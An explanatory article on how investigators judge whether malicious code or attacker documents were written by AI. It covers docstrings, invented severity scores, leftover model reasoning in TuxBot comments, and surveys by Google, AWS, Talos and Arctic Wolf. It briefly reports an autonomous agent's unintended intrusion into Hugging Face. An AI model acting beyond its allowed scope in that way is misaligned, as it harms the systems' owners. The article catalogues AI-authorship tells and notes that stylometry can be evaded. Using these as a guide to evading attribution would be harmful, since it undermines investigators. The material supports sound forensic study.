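# Tells of AI authorship in incident forensics

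## What is being claimed when an incident is attributed to an AI system?

A tell of AI authorship is a feature of a piece of code, a message or a course of action that is more common when an AI system produced it than when a person did, and that nobody added as a label. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn to write from very large collections of human text and code. They reproduce patterns from that material, such as a neat explanation above every function, a placeholder where a name should go, or a severity score that no institution issued. Investigators of cyberattacks now use these patterns as evidence. If a malicious script reads like a programming tutorial, they may conclude that a model wrote it, and sometimes they infer much more than authorship.

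Attribution means reasoning from evidence to the source of an artefact or action. The source may be a kind of author (a person or a machine), a particular model, or a responsible person or organisation. A headline that "AI" was behind an attack can mean any of these, and evidence for one is often useless for establishing another.

### What investigators have to work with

Incident forensics is the work of reconstructing what happened to a computer system after something has gone wrong. *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), written for NIST, the US standards agency, divides the work into four phases. Investigators collect data, examine it to pick out what matters, analyse it to answer the question that started the inquiry, and report the result and how they reached it. Throughout, they have to keep the data unaltered and maintain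 a chain of custody, a continuous record of who has held the evidence.

An artefact is anything an incident leaves behind for investigators, and its usefulness for judging AI authorship depends on how much of its author's writing survives in it. Source code, the text that a programmer types, keeps almost everything, including names, comments, spacing and phrasing. A compiled program keeps much less, because the compiler translates the source into machine instructions and drops the comments. Lindsay Kaye, who runs threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, made this point to Zorz (2026) in *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*. She added that a program's logging messages, the lines of text it prints about its own progress, can still be readable after compilation. Phishing e-mails and ransom notes are prose, so they also carry style. System logs and network records show which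 account ran which command and which machines exchanged data at what time, so they are evidence of conduct more than of writing.

### Docstrings, help menus and severity scores

Many tells appear in parts of a program that the computer does not need. The fragment below is a harmless Python script that counts the lines in a text file.

```python
# Name:     count_lines.py
# Version:  1.0.0
# Author:   Example Team
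# Ticket:   DOC-0412

"""Count the lines in a text file and print the total."""

import argparse

def count_lines(path):
    """Return the number of lines in the file at path."""
    with open(path) as f:
        return sum(1 for _ in f)

parser = argparse.ArgumentParser(description=__doc__)
parser.add_argument("path", help="the text file to read")
args = parser.parse_args()
print(count_lines(args.path))
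```

The four lines at the top that begin with a hash sign are a metadata header, which Python ignores. The two sentences between triple quotation marks are docstrings, which describe what a file or function does. Running the script with `-h` shows a help menu, which Python builds here from the first docstring and the short description of `path`.

Nothing in this fragment indicates that a machine wrote it. *PEP 257*, the Python community's convention for docstrings (Goodger and van Rossum, 2001), advises programmers to give every file a docstring, to phrase a one-line docstring as a command ending in a period, and to write a script's docstring so that it can also serve as the help message. The fragment follows all of that advice. It stands out to an analyst because of its setting. Kaye told Zorz that a comment describing each function is good practice in ordinary software development but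 out of character for someone writing malware (malicious software). Kaye also warned that not all code with such features comes from a model.

The ticket number "DOC-0412" looks like an entry in a company's tracking system. No such entry exists, but nothing in the file shows that. Official-looking details that a model makes up are invented metadata. Investigators can often check them against outside sources, which they cannot do with a tidy comment.

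Security work often refers to CVE identifiers and CVSS scores. CVE is the public catalogue of known software flaws, each with its own identifier. CVSS is the standard formula for scoring a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* page lists CVSS version 4.0 scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as "high" and scores from 9.0 as "critical". The database also offers public calculators, so anyone can work out a score. Official scores come from more than one organization. NIST, which runs the database, used to add its own score routinely, but The Hacker News (2026) reported in April that NIST would generally stop doing so where the body that registered the flaw had already supplied one.

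This matters most for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet patched. (Google Threat Intelligence Group counts only flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was public.) A flaw that nobody has reported has no catalogue entry, so if a script that exploits it includes a CVSS score, either somebody worked the score out or a model made it up.

### Four claims

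An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, distinguish the agent from two parties behind it. The operator sets the agent to work, controls its objectives and holds the account. The provider, which they call the vendor, hosts the model that the agent calls on. With those roles in place, the sentence "an AI did this" comes apart into four claims:

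1. *Authorship*: a model wrote this artefact.
2. *Autonomy*: an agent acted without step-by-step human direction.
3. *Model identity*: the model involved was a particular one, such as a given version of Claude or GPT.
4. *Responsibility*: a particular person or organisation has to answer for what happened.

Attributing an incident to an AI system can involve several claims, some of which may be true while others are false. In an invented case, a museum discovers that someone has copied its donor list, and its staff find a script with many docstrings on the server. The museum's investigator reports that a model wrote the script, that an agent carried out the theft on its own, that the agent ran on a model called Heron, and that the auction house Dunmore is responsible.

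A model may have written the script used in an incident without having acted autonomously. For example, a thief could ask a chatbot for code to export a database table, then log in and type every command by hand. The script's docstrings would look the same whether the thief or the model carried out the attack.

Or the thief did use an agent, gave it one instruction on Friday evening and went to bed, and the agent found the donor list on its own. But it ran on Plover, a rival model with much the same coding habits as Heron, so the investigator is right that the agent acted autonomously and wrong about which model it ran on.

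Or the model really was Heron, and the provider's logs link the session to Dunmore's account. Blaming Dunmore is still wrong, because a former contractor had stolen the account key without anyone at the auction house knowing.

Conversely, an agent may break in with a script that a person wrote and posted online years ago, so the claim of autonomy can be true when the claim of AI authorship is false. The police might even catch the thief without finding out whether a model was involved.

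In the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, the defenders had good evidence that the attack was autonomous while responsibility for it was still an open question. As Chocron and colleagues recount it, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct the agent's actions, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity inside one of its own evaluations. Nobody knew where the agent had come from until the two investigations connected. The case also shows that a party can be responsible for an incident without intending harm, since Chocron and colleagues count it among harms that no operator set out to cause.

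Scholars of cyberattacks distinguished between kinds of attribution well before AI agents existed. Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* separates three answers to the question of who is responsible: a machine, the person who initiated the intrusion, and the party ultimately responsible. In Lin's scenario, a US Defense Department computer is attacked from a machine in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George has taken over the machine from a keyboard in Greece. He belongs to a Russian crime group led by Sergey, who recently had dinner with Ivan, a Russian intelligence officer who complained about that Defense Department site. For Lin, the right answer depends on what the person asking wants to do. Blocking the traffic requires identifying only Karen's machine, while a government considering retaliation needs to know about Ivan.

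An operator who launches an agent fits Lin's middle category, as someone who sets an intrusion in motion. Lin's scheme does not address whether a person pressed the keys or wrote the code, which are the questions of autonomy and authorship that AI adds. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes a related legal distinction. It describes the problem of identifying which human is responsible for what agents do as "thin", and treats identifying the AI itself as a separate and harder problem.

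Attribution claims also differ in how far they go beyond the evidence. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, split the task into how an intrusion worked, what the operation as a whole looked like, and who did it and why. They expected uncertainty to grow from the first question to the last, because forensic artefacts can answer a technical question directly, while conclusions about motive or sponsorship rest more on assumption and judgement. A docstring bears on who wrote a file, which is about as technical as an attribution question gets. Some reports use such evidence to support broader conclusions. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) infers with high confidence, from the structure and content of an exploit script, that a model supported the "discovery and weaponization" of the flaw, although finding a flaw and writing the script are different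 tasks.

### Tells, watermarks and records

Tells are one of several ways an output might be traced to a model. Neither the provider nor the operator put them there as a signal, and anyone who has the artefact can look for them without a key or permission. A watermark is a statistical pattern that someone deliberately places in a model's output so that a person with the right key or method can detect it later. A third way is a plain label, such as a comment reading "written by an AI assistant", which anyone can type.

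A log or account record is separate from the output, so if it survives, it can connect an output to a customer whether or not the output has a recognisable style. Chocron and colleagues assume that a provider keeps the input and output of every call to its model for a limited period, along with the call's time, session and account. The museum can see what happened on its server but not the calls to Heron. Heron's provider can see those calls, but it can't see what the agent did with the answers and has no quick way to find the relevant session. Even a perfect match only leads to an account, and in the museum case the account belonged to the wrong people.

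### Attribution by style before language models

People identified authors by their style long before computers existed. Stylometry identifies authors from measurable habits of style, in prose or in code. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) traces its history from literary disputes to the courtroom. The literary examples include a 1901 study of works attributed to Shakespeare and Mosteller and Wallace's 1964 analysis of the *Federalist Papers*. In the 1990s, the Unabomber's brother recognised the style of the bomber's manifesto and proposed an investigation. Courts in the United States and Britain began to admit stylometric analyses as evidence in the same period.

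Malware analysts developed their own, rougher methods. *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade, 2016) describes those used at the security company Kaspersky Lab and elsewhere. Windows programs usually record when their author compiled them, so with enough samples an analyst can plot a group's working day and guess its time zone. Language settings in a file may reflect those of the developer's computer. Broken English in an error message is a clue, and so is a debug path, which lists folder names from the developer's computer and sometimes ends up in the finished program with a username in it. Analysts also link attacks that share servers, passwords or stretches of code, on the reasonable assumption that programmers reuse what has worked before.

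Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade had little faith in the certainty this produced and called the result "a series of intuitions". Cloud Atlas, one of the groups they describe, shows why. It left Arabic text in the BlackBerry version of its malware, Hindi characters in the Android version and the string "God_Save_The_Queen", while most of its connections appeared to come from South Korea. Analysts believed the group was probably Russian-speaking. It had either borrowed code from many sources or planted the clues.

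Code stylometry promised a more systematic way to identify a program's author. Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015), in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, used solutions from Google Code Jam, a contest in which everyone solves the same problems, so that differences between files would reflect the programmer more than the task. They measured each file's layout (such as tabs or spaces) and vocabulary, but the most useful measurements came from its abstract syntax tree, a diagram of how the program's statements nest inside one another. Princeton CITP's *Anonymous programmers can be identified by analyzing coding style* (2015) compares this to the parse tree of a sentence. They trained a classifier on eight files per person and tested whether it could name the author of a ninth. With 1,600 candidates, it was right about 93% of the time (the abstract gives 94%), compared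 with less than 0.1% for random guessing.

Programming style includes the structure of code as well as its layout. Measurements from the syntax tree stay the same when comments are deleted or indentation changes, and layout supplied only 1% of the 928 features the researchers found most important. *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2015) later showed that some of a programmer's style persists in the compiled program. Its method picked the right author 96% of the time among 100 candidates and 83% among 600. On messier code from GitHub, with 50 candidates, the figure was 65%.

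These numbers are impressive, but the task was narrower than the one an incident investigator faces. The main tests were closed-world, meaning that the true author was always on the list, with known samples to compare. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues noted that malware is an open-world problem, in which the author may be somebody the analyst has never come across. In a small open-world test, with 30 known programmers and 420 files by 30 outsiders, they found that they could reject every outsider by discarding any match below 15% confidence. But they said that they had not studied real forensic use, and they left deliberate disguise largely to future work. That gap is serious because earlier research reviewed in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* (2026) found that hiding one's style, or imitating someone else's, can drastically reduce the accuracy of such methods.

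Asking whether a model wrote a script changes the problem again. Instead of choosing from a list of 1,600 suspects, an investigator has to distinguish between two enormous, overlapping populations: code written by people and code written by models that were trained on human code. A model's habits also appear in the work of everyone who uses it, whereas a programmer's quirks belong to one person.

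## Which tells have investigators found in malicious code?

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had, for the first time, found a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Well-known cybercriminals were working together and planned to use this one against many victims at once. It was a Python script that got past two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web browser. Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks its early discovery may have prevented the attack.

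Google's evidence of AI involvement came from the "structure and content" of the code. It gave these examples:

- "an abundance of educational docstrings";
- a "hallucinated" CVSS score among those docstrings;
- detailed help menus;
- a "clean _C ANSI color class", a short block of code that stores the codes for printing coloured text in a terminal.

Google described the help menus and the colour class as part of a textbook style typical of models' training data. It concluded with "high confidence" that the criminals had used a model to help find the flaw and turn it into a working exploit. It did not believe the model was Google's own Gemini.

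### Does the evidence support Google's conclusion?

Docstrings are evidence of AI authorship only if they are rarer in exploits written by people than in those written by AI. Kaye's remark that such comments are out of character for malware authors suggests that they are. But the criminals in this case were planning a joint operation, so whoever wrote the script may have included a help menu and explanations for partners who would run it. A criminal could also have learned the layout from demonstration exploits, which security researchers publish for others to read.

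The help menus and the colour class are weaker evidence. Python can generate a basic help menu with very little code, as in the line-counting script shown earlier, so only the amount of detail could point to a model. Programmers have also copied colour classes between scripts for years.

The severity score looks more promising as a tell because it is the only item on the list that could be false, but Google does not explain how its analysts decided that it was invented. "Hallucinated" could mean that no institution had issued the score. That is true of any score for an unreported flaw, so it would not be evidence that a model wrote the code.

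It could also mean that the score was wrong for this flaw. Under version 3.1 of CVSS, a flaw scores 9.8 if anyone can exploit it easily over the internet, without a victim's help and with the most severe consequences. If the attacker first needs an ordinary user's login and nothing else changes, one of the formula's weights falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score drops to 8.8. The flaw in Google's case required valid login details, so a score of 9.8 would have been hard to defend. An analyst can check this with a CVSS calculator. But a wrong score would not prove that a model wrote it, because people also choose the wrong inputs, and a criminal with something to sell might exaggerate.

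Even if a model wrote the script, a person could have found the flaw and described it to a chatbot, which would have produced the same docstrings and colour class.

Google Threat Intelligence Group makes a separate argument about discovery, based on the type of flaw. The tool's developer had written a fixed assumption about trust into the code, which contradicted the rule that users must pass the second check. Nothing crashed and no single line was obviously wrong. Such a flaw is hard to find with fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected input until something breaks, or with static analysis tools, which scan code for known dangerous patterns. The group argued that leading models excel at finding such flaws because they can compare what code does with what its developer seems to have intended, but conceded that they struggle with the complex permission systems of large organisations.

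This makes discovery by a model plausible and discovery by the older automated tools less likely. It is much weaker evidence against discovery by a person, who could have read the same open-source code and noticed the same contradiction.

Google's later statistics do not settle the matter either. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing which types of flaw are discovered. *Google* (Kovacs, 2026), a SecurityWeek article on that analysis, reported that flaws discovered with AI are more likely to allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine. A flaw that lets an attacker skip a second login check is of a different type. In any case, a pattern across many flaws is weak evidence about who found a particular one.

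Google's high confidence seems reasonable for the claim that a model helped write the script, but too high for the claim that a model helped find the flaw. It is also unclear which model the criminals used. Google believes it was not Gemini but gives no reason. As Gemini's provider, Google could have searched its own records, but finding nothing there would rule out only Gemini.

### Comments that serve no purpose for the attacker

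The same report describes two malware families used against Ukrainian organisations in intrusions that Google linked to Russia. Both contain decoy code, which does nothing useful and makes a malicious program look harmless. The source code of one, CANFAIL, includes comments that label certain blocks as unused. Google Threat Intelligence Group attributed these comments to a model and inferred that the attackers had probably asked it for large amounts of inactive code.

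The comments labeling the padding are better evidence of AI authorship than the docstrings in the zero-day exploit. It is hard to think of a reason for a person to write them, since they would help the analysts the padding is meant to fool. A model asked for filler would normally include a note explaining it.

The other family, LONGSTREAM, contains blocks of coherent but inactive code for administrative chores, including 32 queries that check whether the computer is on daylight saving time. Google thought a model had probably generated this code as well. The evidence is weaker here, because a person could paste the same query 32 times or write a small program to do it, and malware authors were padding their code long before language models existed.

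Comments also featured in a case that Amazon made public in February 2026. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that broke into more than 600 FortiGate network security devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. The intruder had a custom tool for surveying victims' networks, with versions in two programming languages. AWS found comments in it that merely restated the names of functions, as if someone had written "scan the network" above a function called `scan_network`. It listed other signs too:

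- a simple design with far more effort spent on formatting than on function;
- code that read JSON, a common data format, by searching for bits of text instead of using a proper parser;
- compatibility code for features already built into the language, with empty stubs where the documentation should have been.

Several of these are mistakes a beginner would make without AI, and AWS rated this intruder's own skill as low to medium. Clumsy JSON handling would therefore be expected whether or not the intruder used a model. The empty stubs are harder to attribute to inexperience, because a beginner in a hurry has little reason to add documentation placeholders and leave them blank.

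AWS also had evidence beyond the code. The intruder had left AI-generated attack plans on the same publicly accessible server, with time estimates and expected success rates. The server also held so many scripts, in so many languages, that AWS would normally have suspected a well-resourced development team. AWS found that the intruder used at least two commercial model providers, and it once saw the intruder submit the full layout of a victim's internal network and ask for a plan. AWS does not explain how it observed this, but such a request is direct evidence of AI use, unlike a redundant code comment, which only raises suspicion.

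### Leftovers from a conversation

Some tells get into a file because a person pastes in a model's answer without reading it closely. *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* (July 2026), by the security company Huntress, examines a script that an intruder ran on a Windows server on 3 June to list the users and computers on a network. Huntress reconstructed the full script from a Windows log that keeps the contents of PowerShell scripts. The script was titled "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED". Huntress took "FULLY FIXED" as a sign that the intruder had pasted error messages back to a model until it produced a working version.

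The rest of the script had similar tells. The intruder had left an example server name where a real one should have been. The script had five ways of finding the network's main server, when a person would normally choose one or two. It printed its messages in cyan, green, red and yellow, and it finished by building a web page that summarised what it had collected, although an intruder has little need for one.

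Huntress called the script "undeniably AI-generated", which is too strong. Kaye told Zorz that placeholder names such as "MyWindowClass" also turn up in malware because malware writers copy example code from the internet, as they did before chatbots existed. The unedited server name is therefore good evidence that the intruder did not write that part of the script, but weaker evidence that a model did. The colours may also have been a person's choice, since Huntress's own writer admitted to liking them. The five fallbacks and the web page are more persuasive, because a person would have had to put work into them for little benefit. Together, these features make a model by far the most likely author.

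Huntress staff have also asked an AI directly whether AI wrote a script, as shown in a figure in *Reflecting on AI in 2025*. The answer can't add much, because a chatbot has only the same text as the analysts.

The clearest tells come from TuxBot v3 Evolution, malware that takes over internet-connected devices and uses them to flood targets with traffic. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, obtained its complete source code. Several files contained comments in which a model seems to be discussing its own work. One reads "Wait, where is the command?" and another "I created them so I should know?" Others start with "Actually" or "Let's check", or include the label "DECISION:". In one, the writer plans what to do if "the user" insists on including every exploit.

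A programmer working alone would hardly call himself "the user" and wonder what he might insist on, though programmers do write puzzled notes to themselves. Unless somebody planted these comments, they show that a model wrote those parts of the code.

The other evidence from TuxBot is less clear. About 60 files begin with an identical warning that the code is for "educational and authorized security research only". Unit 42 concluded that the model had added the warning and the developer had failed to remove it. That may well be right, but people were putting disclaimers like this on hacking tools long before chatbots existed, and a person could have pasted the same header into every file.

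The code that checks passwords on TuxBot's control server also has a false label. Its headings and comments refer to Argon2id, a modern method for protecting stored passwords. But according to a later comment, the Argon2id library is missing, and the code instead uses an older method and formats the result to look like Argon2id output. Unit 42 called this a hallucination. An analyst can check the label against the code directly below it. A programmer cutting corners could leave the same mismatch, although it would be odd to bother formatting the output to match the label.

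Unit 42 also blamed AI assistance for most of TuxBot's bugs, but its reasoning here is weaker. Some of the program's stored text came out as garbage because two parts of the project used different keys to scramble and unscramble it. In its detailed analysis, Unit 42 attributed this to the developer, who had changed one key without updating the other, but in its conclusion it listed the same bug among the errors that the model introduced. People and models both make such mistakes, so a bug is a poor tell unless something else ties it to a model.

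### Guides and notes found with the tools

Attackers leave behind documents as well as code. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, described a Chinese-speaking crime group that it calls UAT-10147. The group had left a directory on one of its servers open to the internet. Talos recovered material that included a nine-part guide to attacking a certain kind of web server, several Python scripts and a log of findings. Talos described all of these as "created by AI" but did not explain how it could tell.

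An explanation would have helped, because "created by AI" might mean that a model wrote the guide from scratch or that it tidied up a criminal's notes. Talos credited one of the guide's lessons to the attackers' own trial and error, and other passages to the AI. The ninth part records details of a real intrusion, which a model could have written up only if a person or a connected tool had supplied them. Talos did have evidence of AI use unrelated to style. The group had installed PentestGPT, an AI tool that probes systems for weaknesses, and used it against websites.

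In a companion post, Cisco Talos gave reasons for its judgement about Specter, a program the group used to hide other malware on Linux computers. The source code opened with a full list of features, worded like a product specification. Decorative lines of identical width separated more than ten sections. Comments explained basics that anyone able to write such a program would already know. The code also contained three approaches to a single task, labelled "Method 1", "Method 2" and "Method 3", where Talos would have expected a person to pick the best one. Talos concluded with medium confidence that the group had combined AI assistance with human expertise.

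Google based its high confidence on much the same kind of evidence. Neither company explains what would raise or lower its confidence, so "medium" and "high" may not reflect a real difference in the strength of the two cases.

Talos returned to UAT-10147 in December with a much bigger sample of 6,360 files from the group's exposed server, described in *Countering AI with AI* (Chen, 2026). Talos judged that 209 of them, about 3%, had strong indications of AI-assisted creation. The others had features that were mixed, inconclusive or possibly AI-assisted, so Talos did not declare them human-written. Talos also used language models in the analysis. Chen found that they summarised scripts and reconstructed timelines well, but that judgements about AI authorship needed substantially more human review because the risk of unsupported inference was higher.

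The 3% figure is valuable because nobody had picked these files for looking machine-made. The share is low partly because the server also held target lists, password lists, logs and exploits that other people had published. Even so, Talos considers this group an advanced user of AI, and it could make a strong case for AI authorship in only about one file in thirty.

Rapid7, another security company, was equally careful about several README files (short introductory documents) in a different attacker's open directory, writing that their structure and phrasing suggested they "may have been generated with LLMs". Investigators don't have to guess when they have the attackers' prompts. In *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, Biasini (2026) analysed prompt logs that Talos had collected from attackers' machines, which were running tools such as Claude Code and Cursor.

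### Arctic Wolf's survey of 22,331 files

Most of these cases are single finds that an analyst thought worth writing up. The security company Arctic Wolf instead searched for AI-assisted malware in bulk. It used YARA rules, each of which specifies some text or a sequence of bytes so that a program can flag every file containing it. From February 2025 to February 2026, 22,331 distinct files in several malware collections matched Arctic Wolf's AI-focused rules.

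Arctic Wolf's survey counted malicious files that matched its rules for AI-written code, which is different from counting malware that AI wrote. Arctic Wolf based those rules on features it already regarded as signs of AI, including tutorial-style comments, numbered steps, headings in the style of a chatbot's answer, and emojis. The survey can therefore show how often those features occur together with malicious code, but not that they indicate AI authorship. Arctic Wolf also doesn't say how many files it searched, so readers can't work out what share of malware matched.

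The breakdown by rule is revealing:

- Emojis in batch files and similar scripts made up 30% of matches, and a broader emoji rule another 9%.
- Python code that looked model-written, packaged as a standalone program, made up 18%.
- Files with more comment than code made up only 5%, as did leftover disclaimers and similar residue.
- Programs that contact a model while running made up 8%, and programs containing a key to a model provider's service 7%.

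The last group, about 15% of matches, concerns what a program does when it runs. A person can write a program that calls a model without using a model to write it. The largest group depends on emojis, which people can also type.

The monthly count rose from 155 files in February 2025 to 1,441 in March and peaked at 2,454 in August. Arctic Wolf linked this surge to R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. But the survey has no data from before the release for comparison.

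Analysts then read 92 scripts by hand, about 0.4% of the total. They chose the scripts to cover the main scripting languages, unusual behaviour and "distinctive attribution markers". More than half had filenames beginning with "deepseek_". That proportion can't be applied to the other 22,000 files, because the analysts chose these scripts partly for their conspicuous markers.

The DeepSeek name also appeared in folder paths, log files and update code, most often in a program called deepseek_rootkit. Arctic Wolf saw this as a sign that attackers had copied model output and kept the name. That is a reasonable guess, but whoever saves a file can call it anything, so a filename is more like a label than a stylistic habit.

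Stray markers of the form `[citation:N]`, where N is a number, are much better evidence. DeepSeek's chatbot inserts them when it searches the web, to show which source supports a statement. In malware they refer to nothing, and a programmer has no reason to type them. Arctic Wolf counted them among its strongest signals. Investigators can't tell from them how much of the file came from the chatbot, since an author may have pasted in only a few lines.

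Several of the scripts could not work because they contained the line `import mimikatz`, which tells Python to load a library of that name. Mimikatz is a Windows program for extracting passwords, not a Python library, so the scripts stopped with an error before doing any harm. An investigator can look up a module name, just like an invented identifier. A beginner who had heard of Mimikatz might make the same mistake, but Arctic Wolf found the line alongside other signs of model-written code.

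### What remains after compilation

Almost all of this evidence comes from source code or scripts, but investigators often have only the compiled program. With TuxBot, Unit 42 had the source archive as well as compiled copies for 17 kinds of processor. The musings about "the user" were in comments, so the compiled copies would not have contained them.

Kaye told Zorz that when she has to work from decompiled code, an approximate reconstruction of the source from a finished program, she looks for log messages that all follow the same structure and have the good spelling and grammar of a professional codebase. They may also contain emojis. Decompiled code lacks much of the original context, and deliberate obfuscation makes the judgement even harder. Kaye also said that, to her knowledge, she had not yet reverse-engineered malware written entirely by AI in her current job, so her list comes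 from code that only looked AI-assisted.

Part of TuxBot's false password label survives compilation. The comments about Argon2id disappear, but the string "argon2id" remains because the server needs it to build its misleading output. Cisco Talos also found a folder called "AI" in the debug paths of two of UAT-10147's compiled tools and took this as a strong hint of AI assistance, although a folder with that name could hold many things.

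Packaged Python keeps more of the source text than compiled machine code does, but less than a plain script. Tools such as PyInstaller bundle a script into a standalone program without turning it into machine instructions. Packaging removes comments but normally keeps docstrings, unless the developer strips them. If someone packaged the line-counting script shown earlier, an analyst could still recover its docstrings and help text, but not the header with the invented ticket number.

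The table lists the main tells from these cases. Under "likely source" it gives the ordinary human explanation too, where there is one.

| Tell | Where it appeared | Likely source | Does it survive compilation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching docstrings, detailed help menus | Zero-day exploit | A model's habit of explaining, or a person writing for other users | Help text does; docstrings usually do in packaged Python |
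| Invented severity score | Zero-day exploit | A model filling in a familiar field, or a person's own estimate | Only in a docstring or printed text |
| Comments pointing out decoy code | CANFAIL | A model's answer to a request for filler | No |
| Repeated, inactive code | LONGSTREAM | A model, or a person pasting or automating | Partly; compilers may remove code that can never run |
| Comments restating function names | FortiGate intrusions | A model, or an inexperienced programmer | No |
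| Many methods for one task | PowerShell script, Specter | A model's thoroughness, or a cautious programmer | The methods do; comments labelling them do not |
| Placeholder server name | PowerShell script | Unedited model output, or copied example code | Yes, if the program uses it |
| Coloured output, emojis | Zero-day exploit, PowerShell script, survey files | A model's taste, or a programmer's | In printed text, but not in comments |
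| Reasoning about "the user" | TuxBot | Unedited model output | No |
| Safety disclaimer | TuxBot, survey files | A model's caution, or wording that a person pasted in | Only if the program prints it |
| Label that contradicts the code | TuxBot | A model's error, or a programmer's shortcut | Comments do not; the output format does |
| `[citation:N]` markers | Survey files | DeepSeek's web search | Not in comments |
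| "deepseek_" names | Survey files | A name that came with model output, or a person's choice | Often, in paths and log messages |
| Import of a module that does not exist | Survey files | A model's invention, or a beginner's guess | Rarely; most compilers would reject it |
| Uniform, well-written log messages | Compiled malware | A model, or a professional codebase | Yes |
| Attack guides, README files | UAT-10147 and other open servers | A model, perhaps working from a person's notes | Does not apply |

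## Why do language models leave these tells?

A language model writes a file one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software around it picks one, and the process repeats with the longer text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a huge collection of human writing. The model learns the conventions of that writing along with its content.

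Much of the public writing about code comes from people explaining things to other people. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (Figl, Kirchner and colleagues, 2025) describes Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, as a major source of training data. The site holds about 36 million answers. Tutorials, open-source projects and security advisories are also public, but criminals have little reason to publish the tools they write for themselves. A model asked for a script therefore tends to produce the sort of script people publish, with a docstring at the top, a full help menu and an example server name.

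This explanation is an inference from how training works. Providers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can seldom trace a particular docstring to its origin. Some developers have deliberately used textbook material. In 2023, Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft trained a small model, phi-1, on filtered public code and on textbooks and exercises that GPT-3.5 had generated. Such training could pass one model's tutorial style on to the next, but phi-1 is old and is little evidence of what data current models are trained on.

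### A severity score that nobody issued

Suppose that someone asks a model for a script to check whether a computer runs an outdated version of LeafAlbum, an imaginary photo-album program. The model starts with a header in the style of a security advisory:

```text
# Advisory:    Missing login check in LeafAlbum 2.3
# Severity:    High
# CVSS score:
```

In published advisories, a number almost always follows the words "CVSS score". If we treat the whole score as one token, the probabilities for the next entry might look like this (the figures are invented for illustration):

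| Next entry | Probability |
|---|---|
| 7.5 | 0.35 |
| 8.8 | 0.25 |
| Another number from 7.0 to 8.9 | 0.32 |
| Any other number | 0.05 |
| "Pending", "N/A" or a blank | 0.03 |

The script will contain a number 97 times out of 100. If the software always picks the most probable entry, the script will contain 7.5 every time. This calculation doesn't depend on whether anyone has scored the flaw.

The score will also usually match the label "High", because scores from 7.0 to 8.9 appear with that label in the training data. An analyst therefore can't use the match to judge whether the score is genuine.

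Researchers have seen models fill slots in this way with package addresses. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) looked at the packages that models recommended for Go, a programming language whose packages mostly have web addresses. The models generally gave addresses in the right format, often on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, but more than half of the GitHub addresses were invented. One output consisted of the words "your package name", so models can also leave a template's filler text in a slot, like the example server name in the script that Huntress analysed.

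### Do models comment more than people?

In the best evidence from real projects, AI-generated files had a higher proportion of comments than earlier files from the same projects, but a nearly identical proportion of blank lines. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched GitHub for code with comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". They compared 7,471 AI-generated files with 15,424 files written before each project's first known use of AI.

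The search method probably exaggerates the difference. It could only find AI-generated code if a comment labeled it as AI-generated, so the sample left out developers who delete a model's comments.

Models also differ widely from one another. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of comments in the output of 88 models that solved the same programming problems. Comments made up 71.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's tokens and only 0.1% of OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B's, yet both models solved about 81% of the problems. Comments were more than a fifth of the output for 45.5% of the models and less than 2% for about a tenth. A script with few comments could therefore easily come from a model.

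Instructions also affect how often models write comments. In *MultiAIGCD* (2025), a dataset of human and AI code, most of the model-written programs have no comments because the researchers told the models to omit them. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (2025) found that human programmers, like three older models, commented frequently in their solutions to a standard set of coding problems.

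The content of comments may be more useful than their number. AWS's intruder had comments that merely restated function names. Pan and colleagues studied comments from 13 models and distinguished those that explain a choice from those that describe what the code does. In two models with similar success rates, 18.1% and 40.7% of comments explained a choice, and most of the rest described the code. But human programmers also write such descriptions. Figl and colleagues cite an earlier study of Java projects in which comments stating the obvious were among the most common flaws.

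The structure of the code is a less dependable tell. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 human-written functions with versions that three models wrote from the functions' docstrings. The AI versions were about half as long and had about half as many branches. Even with comments removed, their wording was more uniform than the wording of human code and statistically distinct from it. However, the models were mostly older ones, such as GPT-3.5, and saw only a docstring and the function's first line, whereas the human versions had grown inside working projects, where code accumulates special cases.

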